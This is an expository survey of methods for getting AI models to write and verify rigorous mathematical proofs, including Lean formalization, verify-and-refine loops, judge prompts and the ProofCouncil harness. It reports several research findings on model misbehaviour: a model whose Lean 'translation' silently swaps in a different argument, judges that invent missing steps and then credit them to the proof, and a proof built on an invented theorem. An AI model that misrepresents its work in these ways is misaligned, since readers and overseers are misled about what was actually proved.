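| Use Lean | Code in which a program can check every inference | The formal theorem may differ from the intended one |

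The computer scientist Leslie Lamport has long advocated the numbered form, which he calls a structured proof. Each step has its own short proof that names the facts it uses, and a step that is still too large gets numbered steps of its own.

Researchers have tested the half-formal approach mainly as a way to check proofs, by having a model restate a finished proof more precisely and look for errors. Those tests don't show whether a model writes better proofs when prompted to use the same form.

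### The false inference as a numbered proof

In the example from the first section, U is a random number between 0 and 1, and X_n equals n when U is below 1/n and 0 otherwise. A proof includes the claim that the means of X_n tend to 0 "by a standard argument", although every mean is 1. Suppose the prompt asks for numbered steps, a reason for each, and a separate step for every hypothesis of every theorem used.

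| Step | Claim | Reason | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every value of U above 0, X_n tends to 0 | X_n is 0 as soon as n ≥ 1/U | Definition of X_n |
| 2 | There is a variable Y with finite mean such that X_n ≤ Y for every n | | |
| 3 | The means of X_n tend to 0 | Dominated convergence theorem | Steps 1 and 2 |

The gap in the proof is the empty reason in step 2, which can't be filled because no such Y exists. If the value n were replaced by √n, the entry would read "Take Y = 1/√U, which has mean 2", and the proof would be complete.

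The wording of step 2 matters too. "For every n there is a Y with finite mean such that X_n ≤ Y" is true, since Y can be the constant n, but the theorem requires a single Y that works for every n. "Each X_n is bounded by a variable with finite mean" could mean either, and a prompt that asks for explicit quantifiers forces the model to choose one.

The format can't guarantee that every step is justified, though. The model could leave out step 2 and cite only step 1 and the theorem, or write "immediate from the definition" in the empty cell. Someone still has to read the reasons, but the format shows where to find them.

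### Checking proofs in a half-formal format

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) break a proof into modules written in ordinary language. Each module states its premises, conclusion and proof, and the format records which other modules each one relies on. These links must not form a loop, which rules out circular arguments. Shared assumptions, such as "let S be a vector space", pass down from a proposition to the lemmas inside it.

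A model first translates a finished proof into this format. Its instructions forbid repairing the proof or adding missing reasons, because that would hide the gaps the check is meant to find. Another call compares the translation with the original. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the other modules it depends on are correct. Finally, a "calibrator" call reviews the reported errors, discards minor objections and gives a verdict.

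The team ran its checks up to eight times and counted an error if any run reported it. This catches more errors but also raises more false alarms. If each run wrongly flags a sound proof 10% of the time, and the runs are independent, at least one of eight runs will flag it 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57% of the time.

The format helped expose an error in one solution to an olympiad problem. The solution proved that a set S can't contain both d and −d, but a later lemma relied on the stronger claim that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That claim doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies only the first condition. The translation put the earlier result next to the lemma, and the checker noticed the mismatch.

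In eight runs on 200 model-written competition proofs, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps, whether it used the format or checked the original proofs directly. With the format, it wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof. On 100 research papers with errors that their authors later corrected, the format helped it find more of the errors, but both methods missed roughly 40%.

The third test used 16 solutions from First Proof's second batch, in which referees identified 24 errors. Some were gaps in the strict sense. For example, one solution to the question about perpendiculars claimed "without calculation or argument" that certain relations reverse in the required way. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors with the format and 54% without it, a difference of about three errors. About three-quarters of its objections were correct either way. The team kept only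 solutions on which the referees agreed, so the test probably lacks borderline gaps.

The researchers then removed or replaced parts of the method and repeated the test on competition proofs.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| No comparison between translation and original | Slightly worse than the full method, at about a quarter less cost |
| Translation, then one check of the whole proof | Better than a direct check, worse than the full method |
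| Calibrator must accept every reported error | Worse than a direct check |
| No translation, one call per original step with the whole proof in view | Fewer false alarms, but about 56 calls to find as many errors as one direct check |
| No translation, one call per original step in isolation | Worse still |

Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain the gain. The full method needs about ten module checks plus the translation, while a direct check takes one call, but the version with one call per original step used a similar number of calls and didn't do as well. The translation also helped when a single call checked the whole proof, which suggests that the form itself makes errors easier to find. However, without the calibrator to filter the many small objections that a strict format produces, the method did worse than a direct check.

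Barkallah and colleagues also prove a result about the amount of text in each check. If every premise, conclusion and module proof is at most L characters long, and assumptions pass down through at most D levels, a single check needs a context of at most a constant times

L(L + D + 1).

This bound doesn't depend on the number of modules, so doubling a proof's length doubles the number of checks without making any of them longer. The theorem doesn't cover accuracy. The hope is that models make fewer mistakes on short texts and that somebody can break the hard step into short modules.

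All of these results concern checking. Barkallah and colleagues suggest training models to write in the format directly, but leave that experiment to future work. They expect the extra burden to be small compared with finding a correct proof.

### Writing out every detail to expose errors

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* asks the checker to write a longer derivation of each step, following the same route to the same assertion. The checker sorts everything it uses into statements from the proof, outside theorems, and routine background. For each outside theorem, it must give an exact statement, a proof or precise source, and an explanation of why the theorem applies. To explain why the dominated convergence theorem applies, for example, the checker would have to provide the variable Y.

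Every step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" when the derivation is complete, or "flawed" when the checker can point to a specific false statement or invalid inference. The system then uses a separate prompt to re-examine each alleged flaw. It accepts a proof only if every step is verified, and rejects it if a flaw is confirmed or if five attempts in a row make no progress.

The test covered 21 proofs of questions from First Proof's first batch, 11 valid and 10 flawed. The figures are averages over three trials.

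| Checker | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs caught | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.33 of 11 | 7.67 of 10 | 16 of 21 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.33 of 11 | 8 of 10 | 15.33 of 21 |
| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9 of 11 | 9 of 10 | 18 of 21 |
| Codex 5.4, full method | 8 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 18 of 21 |

The paper calls its constraints on derivations and outside theorems indispensable. The table doesn't support that, because reading sentence by sentence without those constraints gave the same number of correct verdicts. The full method caught one more flawed proof but also rejected one more valid one. Someone who mainly wants to avoid accepting false proofs may prefer the full method, but a difference of one proof in each direction is very weak evidence. In the abstract of the conference version, *Step-Level Elaboration Improves Natural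 Language Verification of Research-Level Mathematical Proofs*, the wording is a little more cautious, with the ablation said to "suggest" that the constraints are indispensable.

A much simpler prompt did better than all four. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when told to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps" rather than asked whether the proof was correct. The paper suggests that Gemini's training may have included public discussion of these problems, which is plausible, since First Proof had published solutions and comments. The experiment therefore can't show how much the wording contributed.

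The paper describes the full method's three failures to verify a valid proof as "pedantic hyper-rigor". Two of these proofs answered a question about a positive semi-definite matrix, meaning a symmetric matrix A for which xᵀAx is never negative, and divided by its diagonal entries. The checker objected because the definition allows some of these entries to be zero, as in the matrix with 0 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Specialists in that area assume the diagonal entries are positive, because the matrices they work with typically have this property.

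The third proof concerned a subgroup of a real semi-simple Lie group, a kind of continuous symmetry group. Specialists on this question assume such groups are linear, meaning that matrices can represent them, but the general definition doesn't require this. The checker did not add the assumption, but it accepted the proof when it also received the reference solution and the problem's initial conditions.

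A specialist fills in such conventions without noticing, but a student might get stuck just as the checker did. One sentence in the proof would be enough for both the student and the checker, so a prompt that asks for formal precision should also ask the model to state the conventions it relies on. Otherwise, a strict checker may focus on conventions instead of the hard step.

### Writing proofs in a minimal formal language

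*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) provides more direct evidence about writing. It tested 24 models on logic problems with no mathematical content, so a model couldn't rely on remembered theorems. Many of the tasks required a proof language whose rules fit in a short prompt. A program checked the proofs, tolerating small deviations in notation and identifying the first substantive error.

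Scores varied widely among models that perform similarly on other tests. On one of the simpler proof-writing tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. On a harder task, o3 scored 22% and o4-mini 6%. Newer models have replaced all of these.

As models improved, they began to do well on several of the basic tasks. The strongest often had a good overall strategy but made mistakes carrying it out in the formal language. Tasks that required tracking many combinations at once, or building long proofs from very small inferences, remained far from solved. A strict format can therefore make a model with the right idea fail on details. In prose, a reader might correct the same mistake without noticing it, or be misled by it.

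Models also wrote inferences in proofs that they rejected in isolation. For instance, a model might conclude A from "A implies B" and B in the middle of a proof, but correctly reject that inference when asked about it alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found this inconsistency even in top models. It matches the earlier results on Putnam shortcuts and is a reason to check steps separately even after asking for a precise proof.

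### What Lean guarantees

If Lean accepts a proof and has no relevant bug, the formal theorem follows from its stated assumptions, its definitions, and Lean's axioms. Such a proof can't omit a needed hypothesis unnoticed. For example, the dominated convergence theorem in Lean's mathematical library requires the bound Y as an input, along with proofs that Y has a finite mean and bounds every X_n, so a model can't honestly finish the proof without supplying them.

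A model can still leave steps unproved or prove the wrong statement. Lean has a placeholder for assuming a result without proof, which is useful in drafts. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 model-written proofs because they relied on this placeholder, even though the code had compiled. A program can search for the placeholder, so this problem is easy to catch.

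A wrong theorem statement is harder to catch. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* lists three ways it can happen: the code may define a term differently from the paper, the statement may lack a hypothesis, or nothing may satisfy its conditions. The X_n example illustrates the last of these. A model asked to formalise "the means of X_n tend to 0" could write this theorem instead:

If some Y with finite mean satisfies X_n ≤ Y for every n, then the means of X_n tend to 0.

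This is true, and Lean would accept a proof of it. But no such Y exists, so the theorem implies nothing about the means of X_n, and the gap is now in the statement rather than the proof.

*FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark of research in theoretical computer science, suggests that formal theorem statements are weaker than proofs. Experts had to revise 31% of the formal statements but only 15% of the formal proofs and 13% of the proofs in ordinary language.

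Careful prompts can help here. *AIProver* (2026) has the model match each clause of the English theorem to the part of the Lean statement that expresses it. The model must then check whether the Lean statement contains anything that isn't in the English, which the prompt calls "the half that gets skipped." This check would expose the added condition about Y in the example above. The system in *PaperFormalizer* (2026) stops and asks the author whenever a statement has more than one reading or a repair would weaken a main result.

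No mechanical check can remove the need to judge whether a formal statement S matches an informal question Q, as *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) explains. A machine can compare S only with a formal version of Q, called S′, and someone still has to decide whether S′ expresses Q. A language model can make that judgement, as in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), where a model picks the matching Lean statement from a short list. But the model can be wrong, so its answer doesn't carry the guarantee that Lean gives for the proof.

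Mathematicians had this trouble long before computers. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives the example of Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 for the corners, edges and faces of a solid. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each as an ordinary cube, so V − E + F is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 instead of 2. Euler had assumed a solid without holes or cavities, and mathematicians took about a hundred years to work out the right definition.

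Lean's software can also fail. According to DeMillo and Lipton, AI tools exposed bugs in the summer of 2026 that let invalid proofs through, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture. (The conjecture is that any starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd.) Independent checking programs offer some protection because disagreement between them can reveal bugs that neither would catch alone (Lean project, 2026). But at least one independent checker, Nanoda, accepted the same invalid proofs because it had the same flaw.

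### When the checked proof differs from the written one

Even if Lean has accepted the right theorem, the accompanying prose may still contain a gap. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1,

which is never negative for x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof based on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorisation can't be right, since it gives −1 at x = 0, where p is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the original argument was sound.

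This happens because the model revises its code until Lean accepts it, and Lean doesn't compare the code with the prose. If the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it, but it may do so even when the argument is right. In another test, Bastounis and colleagues gave the model a correct proof that first changed coordinates to simplify a matrix. The model left out that step and used a different argument.

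They found the same thing in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. OpenAI published a paper together with a Lean proof. One lemma in the paper bounds m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of a given function F. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, so it proves a weaker bound.

The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves of different frequencies k in two dimensions. With m + 4 derivatives of F under control, the wave of frequency k in F is at most about |k|^−(m+4). Solving the equation costs one factor of |k|, and taking m derivatives costs |k|^m, which leaves

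|k|^(1 + m − (m + 4)) = |k|^−3.

These terms have a finite sum in two dimensions, so the paper's bound looks sound. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and sums |k|^−4 instead. The mismatch therefore doesn't suggest an error, but the Lean proof doesn't confirm the lemma as the paper states it. For a second bound, which involves pressure, the paper and the Lean proof differ in both the formula and the method of proof. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong.

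GPT-6 Astra helped find such differences. When the researchers named a lemma they were concerned about and asked for discrepancies, it found the extra derivative in under four minutes and gave references to the paper and the code. They still had to check its answer by hand, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to compare that translation with the original. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve. That result applies to a method that must work for every possible text, so it doesn't rule out people or models comparing one particular paper with its Lean code.

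### The cost in length and readability

More precise proofs are usually longer, but length alone is a poor measure of how hard they are to read. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* introduces a benchmark called ProofRank, which compares correct solutions to 382 competition problems on five measures:

- **Conciseness:** how much of the text a model can cut without changing the argument.
- **Computational ease:** how little the proof relies on heavy calculation.
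- **Cognitive simplicity:** how easy the ideas are to follow.
- **Diversity:** how many different methods a model uses over four attempts.
- **Adaptivity:** whether a model can find a proof by a requested method.

Conciseness is based on a proof's original word count divided by its shortened word count. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratio averaged 3.5, so a typical 700-word proof would shrink to 200 words. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the most concise proofs and relied least on calculation. The paper doesn't treat conciseness as always better, because an expert may prefer a compressed argument that a student can't follow.

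Prompts could change the conciseness, computational ease and cognitive simplicity of individual proofs, but correctness often fell moderately. Each model largely kept its usual style. These prompts didn't ask for formal precision, so the drop in correctness may differ for prompts that do. Still, the results show that an instruction about presentation can affect whether the mathematics is right.

With Lean, the increase in length is far greater. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's agents formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in about 13 million lines of code. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) observes that formal proofs from such projects are too large for any one person to read and check. Macbeth (2025) cleaned up several AI-written Lean proofs by hand and found much of their content irrelevant, noting that training had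 rewarded the systems only for producing a proof, not for making it short or good.

AI-written prose can be unreadable too. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that the AI-generated draft behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 250,000 pages. Alpöge published a four-page brief instead because posting the draft seemed inappropriate.

### Is an unreadable proof worth having?

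DeMillo and Lipton think that machine-checked proofs have almost no value. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing its proof. In a 2026 paper, the two apply this argument to OpenAI's October release. They write that a machine-checked proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not verified, and doesn't explain why the argument works or give a student a technique to use elsewhere. Since people can read only so much, DeMillo and Lipton regard a flood of such proofs as pollution.

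Some of their claims are too strong, such as the prediction that for truly interesting theorems "formal provers will always report *FAILED*" because the definitions will never be entirely right. Experts have accepted the formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is certainly interesting. Lean has also confirmed Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. That proof is more than 500 pages long, so it was daunting to check by hand.

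The strongest reply on readability predates their paper and comes from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who was answering a September declaration by 25 Fields medallists. His response appears in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards for understanding and proof have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof took decades, runs to thousands of pages, and is more than any one person can fully absorb. A group of people may likewise have to interpret what an AI system produces.

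This answers the claim that a proof must fit in one reader's head, but not the complaint about attention, because a group that spends months interpreting one AI proof can't spend them on another.

A later result weakens the claim that a formal proof conveys only one bit. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, the startup Axiom Math found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine. Writing a formal proof can therefore show readers which steps in the prose need repair, and *PaperFormalizer* recommends formalisation to authors for the same reason. Formalisation has also quickly become easier. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) used case studies to argue that it was often practical for authors to include such proofs, and by November 2026 Anthropic could repeat its 11-day formalisation in 30 hours.

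DeMillo and Lipton would still allow Lean proofs, but they want someone to extract the ideas and explain them. A prompt can ask for a short prose proof that argues the hard step in full and a Lean proof that covers the details. Since the two may differ, the prompt should also ask the model to name the Lean theorem that corresponds to each lemma in the prose proof and to list every difference between their statements.

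## What does wording add when the proof is also checked and revised?

Prompts can also be used in a loop, where one model call drafts a proof, another checks it and lists the faults, and a third revises it. The checking and revising repeat until the proof passes or the budget runs out. Each call has its own prompt, so wording can affect the draft, the list of faults and the decision to accept. But a loop uses much more computation than a single query, which makes the effect of the wording hard to isolate.

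### A loop for the 2025 olympiad

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, tested such a loop on the six problems of that year's IMO. One model did every job in a given run, either Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, without web search or code. The loop has six steps:

1. The model drafts a solution.
2. It reviews the draft and tries to improve it.
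3. A separate call checks the solution and writes a report of its faults.
4. An optional call reviews that report and deletes mistaken objections.
5. The model revises the solution and sends it back to step 3. If it disagrees with an objection, it rewords the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
6. The system accepts a solution that passes the check five times, and rejects one that keeps showing serious faults.

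The drafting prompt demands rigour but permits a partial solution. It says that a correct answer reached by flawed or incomplete reasoning counts as a failure. If the model can't find a complete solution, it must not write one that merely looks correct. It should instead give only significant partial results that it can prove, such as a key lemma, some of the cases, or an upper bound without a proof that anything attains it. The response must begin by stating whether the solution is complete or partial.

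The checking prompt forbids repairs and defines two categories of fault. A critical error is a false statement or an invalid inference, such as deducing A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. With 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, that would give 2 > 4. A justification gap is a step with an incomplete argument, though its conclusion may be right. The prompt's example is swapping a limit and an integral without giving a reason, which is also the fault in the earlier claim that the means of X_n converge to 0.

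The category determines what the checker does next. After a critical error, it skips everything that depends on the error but still checks independent parts, such as other cases. After a justification gap, it assumes the step's conclusion and continues, so its report shows the reviser whether the rest of the proof would hold if the missing argument were supplied. Labelling a fault as a gap doesn't mean it can be repaired, though. In the X_n example it can't be, because the step's conclusion is false.

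Requiring five passes makes it harder for a flawed proof to get through. If each check catches a certain flaw half the time, independently of the others, the flaw survives all five with probability 1/32, or about 3%. Over a long search the risk adds up, though. Among 20 such drafts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 0.47.

Repeated checks also don't help with a flaw that the checker always misses. At IMO 2026, the system built by Moshkov and colleagues required 16 perfect scores out of 16, but the false symmetry argument described earlier had also received unanimous approval.

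With each of the three models, Huang and Yang's loop solved five of the six problems. It failed on Problem 6, which is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that leave exactly one square uncovered in every row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. Gemini's attempted proof relied on the false assumption that a tile is on the same side of the uncovered square in every row it covers. If the uncovered square is in column 4 of one row and column 1 of the next, a single tile can cover columns 2 and 3 of both rows, which puts it to the left of one uncovered square and to the right of the other.

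For comparison, MathArena let each model write 32 solutions to each problem and pick its own best one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. Huang and Yang reported 85.7% for their own result, but five out of six is 83.3%, and 85.7% would correspond to 36 of the 42 points. Their first runs with Gemini included hints to use induction on one problem and analytic geometry on another. Later runs solved both problems without the hints but used more computation.

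Huang and Yang's evidence for the IMO result is the proofs, which they print in full. MathArena tested the method more independently by running their published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 IMC, a contest for university students. The loop scored 94.5%, which would have placed it 3rd among 434 human contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed it 92nd. The code was public before the contest, so nobody could have tuned it to those problems.

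All three models are obsolete, so these scores are only of historical interest. The procedure is still used, however. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) applies it with up to 30 rounds of solving, checking and revising, and also trains its model on that kind of repair.

### Words, computation or checker?

The loop uses a different drafting prompt from the 32-sample baseline, allocates computation differently, and adds a checker whose reports guide revision. Huang and Yang don't report how many tokens or runs each solution took, so their comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

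Huang and Yang's observations suggest that the drafting prompt was not enough. They read some of the first drafts and found the quality "pretty low", even though the prompt had demanded rigour in every step. The drafts improved noticeably in step 2. They explain both results by the model's limited token budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro could reason for at most 32,768 tokens per call, a first draft nearly always used them all, and even a trivial fact could take a few thousand. Step 2 gave the model a second budget to continue the same work.

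Extra computation can therefore mean more attempts or longer work on one attempt. If thirty-two drafts all run out of room, there may be no complete proof among them to select. Shao and colleagues describe the same limit in DeepSeekMath-V2, which could recognise that its proof was invalid but could not fix everything within 128,000 tokens. Its proofs of olympiad problems improved as the team raised the maximum number of revision rounds from one to eight. But the model's own verifier scored the proofs, and every round added computation as well as feedback.

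More attempts by the same model may also bring little. Moshkov and colleagues found that doubling one Nemotron version's attempts added little, whereas a second version solved problems the first could not. Their system therefore began each problem with 384 attempts, 16 from each of three versions with each of eight prompts. The prompts asked for different strategies, such as starting with lemmas, comparing several routes or searching for a counterexample. Here the wording serves to vary the attempts, which a general request for rigour doesn't do.

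An experiment could separate the causes by running the loop with a plain or demanding drafting prompt and a plain or demanding checking prompt, in all four combinations and with the same token budget. A fifth version would use that budget to continue the draft without a checker. Huang and Yang's results don't replace this experiment. The better-controlled evidence concerns only the checker, because researchers can give the same finished proofs to the same judge and change only the instructions.

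### The same judge with different instructions

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, did this with a small open model, Qwen3-30B. The model judged each proof five times and the majority verdict was used, so every prompt had the same number of calls. One prompt was general, one came from the Open Proof Corpus, and one, called GIMO, came from a "Gemini Agent". MathArena uses that name for Huang and Yang's loop, so GIMO is apparently their checking prompt.

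The judge assessed 204 human-labeled competition proofs. It also assessed solutions, half right and half wrong, to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. The last column follows from the reported figures and that even split.

| Prompt | Correct proofs accepted | Accepted proofs that were correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 99.9% | 18.3% | 74.9% | about 54% |
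| Open Proof Corpus | 100.0% | 22.9% | 67.4% | about 44% |
| GIMO | 87.1% | 57.6% | 15.5% | about 8% |

For every ten correct proofs in the set, the model accepted all ten and about 45 flawed ones with the general prompt. With the GIMO prompt, it accepted about nine correct proofs and six flawed ones. That is a large gain from wording alone, although a longer prompt can also make the model write more in each call.

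The results on numerical answers are less encouraging. With GIMO, the judge rejected about 85% of the solutions that had the right answer. Of the solutions it accepted, only 64.9% had the right answer, compared with 58.2% for the general prompt. Some of the rejected solutions may have reached the right answer by unsound reasoning, and the judge would have been correct to reject those. But GIMO seems mostly to have made the judge more reluctant to accept any solution.

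Training the judge had a similar effect to the stricter wording. After reinforcement learning on human-labelled proofs, the judge's precision (the share of accepted proofs that were correct) rose from 22.9% to 54.0% with the Open Proof Corpus prompt, and the difference between that prompt and GIMO largely disappeared. Precision on numerical answers barely changed. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to recognise the style of incorrect proofs, such as missing justifications, more than to assess the mathematics.

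They also show that a judge's accuracy can be misleading. On test proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, a rule with no mathematics in it was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It rejected every proof for a problem that mentioned a triangle, and otherwise accepted only proofs containing three hyphens in a row. The rule works because models often fail at geometry and OpenAI's stronger models tended to separate sections with hyphens.

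### Accuracy and consistency in 2026

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues compared six newer models as judges of olympiad-level proofs in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (April 2026). Two were leading commercial models of the time, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four were smaller open models. Human experts had graded the proofs, and on two of the three datasets only a grade of 7 out of 7 counted as correct.

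The study measures balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. Across datasets and prompts, scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a low reasoning setting. The open models scored lower than the commercial models mainly because they accepted flawed proofs more often, by 13.3 percentage points on average. The two groups' average rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points.

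The judges varied more in consistency, which Naik and colleagues measured by asking each judge about the same proof three times and counting how often all three verdicts agreed. The open models were up to about 25 points less consistent than the commercial ones. Even the least consistent commercial setting, again Gemini 3.1 Pro with low reasoning, was about 7.6 points more consistent than the best open model. More reasoning made every judge more consistent.

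GIMO, which had helped the small judge in 2025, now caused the largest losses. It lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.2 with high reasoning by 27.3 points because the judge rejected too many correct proofs. The effect probably reversed because strict wording helps a judge that accepts nearly everything but harms one that is already strict. The 2025 test also contained few correct proofs, so it penalised over-rejection less. In a loop, a wrongly rejected proof can still be accepted later, and Huang and Yang's fourth step is meant to remove false objections. A strict checking prompt can therefore be useful in a loop even if it makes a poor stand-alone judge.

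Naik and colleagues found two common ways that judges accept bad proofs. In one, the judge repeats the flawed inference and approves it. In the other, it invents the missing argument itself and then credits the proof with it. One of their prompts uses the second tendency by asking the judge to repair the proof and to mark it incorrect if it needed any repair.

They used Claude Code, a programming agent, to search for prompts that would expose such errors. With twelve prompts combined, GPT-OSS-120B identified 137 of 140 known errors, compared with 108 using the strictest single prompt. Another model had labelled the errors with the help of correct solutions, and the team checked only 15 of those labels by hand. The prompts were too harsh for ordinary grading because, with some of them, the model rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs.

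A second search produced a more balanced set of eight prompts, used across 12 calls. A general grading prompt runs five times, and seven specialised prompts run once each. The specialised checks include a search for the first invalid step, a check of every theorem's hypotheses, and a comparison of what the problem asks with what the proof shows. The system accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls accept it.

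On the ProofBench dataset, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, about level with the commercial models. Naik and colleagues report the largest overall gains as 9.1 points in accuracy and 15.9 in consistency. The accuracy gain on ProofBench is 9.7 points, so their maximum may be an average over datasets. The improvement carried over to models the prompts had not been tuned for.

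Twelve calls use more compute than one, so the team ran two controls with Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. Merging all the instructions into one prompt and running it once did about as well as the original short prompt. Running the best single prompt 12 times and counting votes did worse than the varied prompts in both accuracy and consistency. Since this second control also used 12 calls, it shows that varying the wording of the checks helps more than repetition alone.

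A small calculation shows why repeating one prompt can leave the verdict unstable. Suppose a judge is unsure about a proof and accepts it two times out of three. In 12 independent calls, the number of acceptances averages eight, exactly the threshold, and the proof passes about 63% of the time. Three complete runs would agree with probability

0.63³ + 0.37³ ≈ 0.30.

If eight of twelve differently worded calls always accept the proof and the other four always reject it, the number of acceptances is eight every time and the verdict never changes. A stable verdict can still be wrong, so the measured gain in accuracy matters more than this argument about stability.

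The control has some weaknesses. The search tried 30 rounds of prompts and voting rules on graded proofs, while the repeated prompt had only its threshold tuned. Some of those graded proofs came from one of the three test datasets, although the other two were new to the system. The experiment also tests only judging, so it doesn't show how many more correct proofs a check-and-revise loop would produce with the better judge.

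### ProofCouncil against a single query

The harness that led First Proof's second and third batches applies these ideas to research problems. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used in the second batch. An author, GPT-5.5 Pro, writes the proof and keeps notes on failed attempts. A critic, the same model in a separate conversation, reviews each draft. The author can also consult a council of three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or send a calculation to a programming agent.

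Under its prompt, the author must write a complete, rigorous solution and must not stop at "this remains to be proved" while it has a plausible way forward. If gaps remain, it must end the proof with a list of them, stating where each one is, what it tried and what would close the gap. A proof with such a list can't count as finished. The critic must look for unproved lemmas, missing hypotheses and vague arguments, and check citations online.

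ProofCouncil returned solutions to nine problems, and six passed. On the same nine, a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro passed four. ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem and the single query about $12. Their results differed only on Problems 3 and 5, both of which ProofCouncil passed. If the two systems were equally good, two differences would both favour the same system half the time, so this result is weak evidence on its own. In First Proof's third batch, ProofCouncil again passed two more problems than a single query, this time to GPT-6 Astra, at about 50 times the cost.

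According to the cost table in Abouzaid and colleagues, the ProofCouncil harness cost only $215 in total to run on the four problems that both systems solved. It cost $2,970 on the other five, which produced its two extra passes.

Neither comparison separates the effect of wording from that of computation. The single query already had a demanding prompt, so asking for rigour can't by itself explain ProofCouncil's advantage. But ProofCouncil had different instructions, roughly 30 times the budget, a critic, extra tools and help from other models, all at once.

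Problem 5 shows what the combination could achieve. The proof needed absolute continuity, meaning that events of probability zero under one distribution also have probability zero under another. The single query justified this with a result that holds only almost everywhere. ProofCouncil proved it with a new estimate, and all three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. The model that wrote ProofCouncil's solution was the same one used for the single query, so it could supply the missing step, at least with help. Schmitt and colleagues credit the council with useful ideas on this problem.

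Both systems failed on Problem 4. The single query relied on the invented theorem described earlier. ProofCouncil made some progress, reduced the problem to an inequality it couldn't prove, and clearly stated that the main result was still open. The prompts may have contributed to this difference. The single query was told not to return "until a complete proof is achieved", whereas ProofCouncil was told how to report gaps. But a critic that looks up citations could have caught the invented theorem under either prompt.

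### What the critic catches and misses

ProofCouncil's critic normally keeps the history of earlier rounds, but the system resets it every three rounds. When a critic with history accepts a proof, a fresh one must approve it too. On Problem 10, the critic with history accepted the proof in seven different rounds, and the fresh critic rejected it every time. The referees later found the solution incomplete. Both critics were the same model with nearly the same strict instructions, so the difference probably came from the earlier exchanges and the author's comments on each draft, which the fresh critic doesn't get at this stage.

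An and colleagues had a similar problem while building QED. When one session both wrote and checked a proof, the model tended to accept its own reasoning. Moving the check to a separate call removed the shared context, but the same model still often missed subtle flaws in its own proofs. An and colleagues give no error rates, so it isn't clear how much a different model would have helped.

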